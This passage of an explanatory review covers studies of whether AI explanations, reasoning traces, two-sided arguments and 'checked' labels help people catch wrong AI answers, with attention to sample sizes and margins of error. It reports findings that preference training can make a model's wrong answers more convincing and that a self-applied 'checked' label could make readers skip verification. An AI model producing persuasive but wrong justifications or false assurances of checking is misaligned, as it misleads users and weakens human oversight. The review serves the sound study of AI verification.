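By this measure, the group that saw only the answers did worst, at 47.3%. The other four groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups were recruited in the same way and had the same limits.

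The groups are too small to show much either way. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the difference between two groups has a margin of about 14. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments for and against could therefore be chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is just large enough to be statistically significant, but only if we treat each person's judgments as independent. Differences between groups in the last column of the table are even less certain, with a margin of about 19 points.

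People accepted around half of the wrong answers whichever explanation they saw, and even when they saw none. It isn't clear that any of the explanations made this over-reliance worse.

The phrase "regardless of correctness" better describes the Google DeepMind result with the full output. The contrast may be partly due to the studies' different baselines. At Google DeepMind, raters without help saw no AI verdict, so the comparison includes the influence of the verdict itself. In the exam study, everyone saw the model's answer, so the comparison measures only what an explanation adds.

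#### Who benefits from an explanation

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or couldn't solve the problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with the trace. On problems they said they knew how to solve, they judged 80.0% correctly with no explanation and 63.6% with the trace. An explanation may help someone who would otherwise be guessing but distract someone who can check the answer directly.

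These subgroups are even smaller, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also gives little support to the study's advice to show people who can't solve a problem arguments on both sides. In that group, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both accuracy and false trust.

The share of wrong answers matters as well. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, those who saw only the answer would have judged 59% correctly. Seeing the trace would have raised this to 72%, and seeing the arguments for and against would have raised it to 66%. Accepting every answer unread would have judged 90% correctly, but would have let every error through.

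### Arguments for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues had already tested contrasting explanations for fact-checking, which show people both sides of a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, these explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. Showing people retrieved text avoided over-reliance.

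The exam study's comparison of the two kinds of explanation written afterwards is consistent with this. Adding the arguments against an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, from 58.0% to 46.9%, and acceptance of right answers by 6 points. Both changes are within the margin of error.

Jain and colleagues tested a version in which raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This caused no measurable over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next-longest kind of help, and the model had no training in arguing for both sides. Raters may have ignored the outputs.

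Two-sided explanations therefore seem less risky than one-sided ones, but there is no clear evidence that they make people better judges. A fluent model can usually argue for either side. In the kitchen photograph, it could point out that the object above the door is round like a clock and also that it has no visible hands, so the reader still has to look at the object.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

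Accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helped, because some answers are easy to judge without one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called *error verifiability* that takes this into account. Raters judge answers with and without the model's justification. The answers then fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was correct. The score is the average accuracy with the justification across the four groups:

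*v* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

Each *a* is the raters' accuracy in one group when they can see the justification. All groups count equally, as in balanced accuracy, so someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5 no matter how often the model is right.

The researchers tested justifications on 19 university students, who judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right in 127 of 152 judgments (83.6%) when they saw only the answer and in 123 of 152 (80.9%) when they also saw the justification, so the justifications made no clear difference.

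These students had passed a placement test and could often check an answer by working it out. When language models had to judge the same answers without first reasoning, seeing the justification raised their scores from 55.0% to 84.8%. Like the exam study, this suggests that justifications are most useful to readers who can't solve the problem themselves.

For their larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. These agreed moderately well with the students (a kappa of about 0.5), so the results are indirect evidence about people. Training greatly improved the accuracy of two small open models but did little for verifiability. One stage, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, seemed to make errors harder to spot. When raters had missed an error in one model's school mathematics answers, the justification enabled them to catch it 71.7% of the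 time before this stage and 60.2% of the time afterwards.

This would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. But a better model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot regardless of how the model justifies its answers. The same problem affects the comparison of seven models, in which the most accurate models tended to give the least verifiable answers.

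Two methods improved the verifiability of justifications. For mathematics, the model compared its answer with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the justification included the results of an outside fact-check. Both gave readers information that the original justification lacked, as the quotations did at Google DeepMind. Rewriting justifications in a different style or adding words that express the right degree of confidence didn't improve verifiability.

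### "Checked" labels and double-check buttons

A "checked" label is the shortest account a model can give of its answer, and it may be the most misleading, because it suggests that the checking is done. If the models in the VeriMap study had put this label on every answer they accepted, it would have appeared on 71% of their wrong answers.

Neither the exam study nor the Google DeepMind study tested such a label. In the closest condition, Jain and colleagues' raters saw only the AI's overall verdict on a sentence. The verdict improved their accuracy when it was right; when it was wrong, they were less accurate than without help, but not significantly so.

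A bare verdict may still be unsafe. The drop was significant when raters also saw the confidence score, but the drop with the verdict alone may be about the same size. On the researchers' scale, the experiment's non-significant drops ranged from about half the size of the significant one to nearly the same size.

A "checked" label could also have a larger effect in everyday use. The raters' job was to check facts, and the screen told them that the verdict was a prediction that might be wrong. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has a different aim and may skip the check because of the label. The verdict in the experiment also came from a separately trained model, so it was more independent than a true self-check would be, although that model belonged to the same family as the one that wrote the sentences.

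Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, built a tool for people who design apps and websites. Its double-check function compares an AI's answer with content on the web and highlights passages in blue if it finds something similar and in red if it doesn't. The tool can also compare the answer with a company's own data and with answers from other AI models. It then ranks answers by how many of these checks they pass.

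Twenty practitioners used existing chatbots to find a problem with Netflix's interface, then did the same task with the new tool. They rated both on five criteria, including efficiency, control and trust. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average total was −0.1 for the chatbots and 3.65 for the new tool.

These results show that people liked the tool and trusted it more, but not that they made better judgments, because the researchers didn't measure whether the answers people accepted were right. Everyone also used the new tool second, when they already knew the task, and the study can't separate the effect of the double-check function from that of the other features. Finding similar text on the web doesn't prove a claim, since common mistakes appear there too. One participant was still unsure whether the tool's results were correct, which seems sensible.

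A direct test would show people the same captions with and without a "checked" label, including labels on wrong captions, and compare how many of the wrong ones they accept. It would also need to measure trust in unlabeled captions, because readers may come to distrust those even when they are right. If people accept about half of the wrong captions to begin with, reliably detecting a 10-point change would take about 390 judgments of wrong captions per condition, around four times as many as in the exam study.

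### Stated trust and measured reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI takes much less work than planting errors and counting how many they accept. But their answers may be poor predictors of what they do.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. About two-thirds said they double-check information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say this (a correlation of 0.01). When Pyae left out five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, so people who trust chatbots more may still check slightly less. The survey had only one question on each point and relied on people's own reports of how often they check, which may not match what they do.

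Stated intentions can also show that a safeguard may not work as planned. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people evaluated a system for writing literature reviews that requires a person to approve each stage. After using it briefly, 22 of them (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The system can't ensure that people read the material before they click "approve". The survey didn't measure how many errors they would have let through.

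Trust may also respond to the wrong signals. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article with AI and manual tools. The participants' trust grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI gave inconsistent answers. Trusting agreement between tools is reasonable only if they don't share the same mistakes.

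After each problem, participants in the exam study said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument, which a different model wrote afterwards, was rated helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses. The reasoning trace was rated helpful in only 56.5%, although it was the only one of these texts that the answering model had written while working on the problem. Yet people who saw the one-sided argument accepted the most wrong answers.

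People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). They rated the trace after deciding, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.
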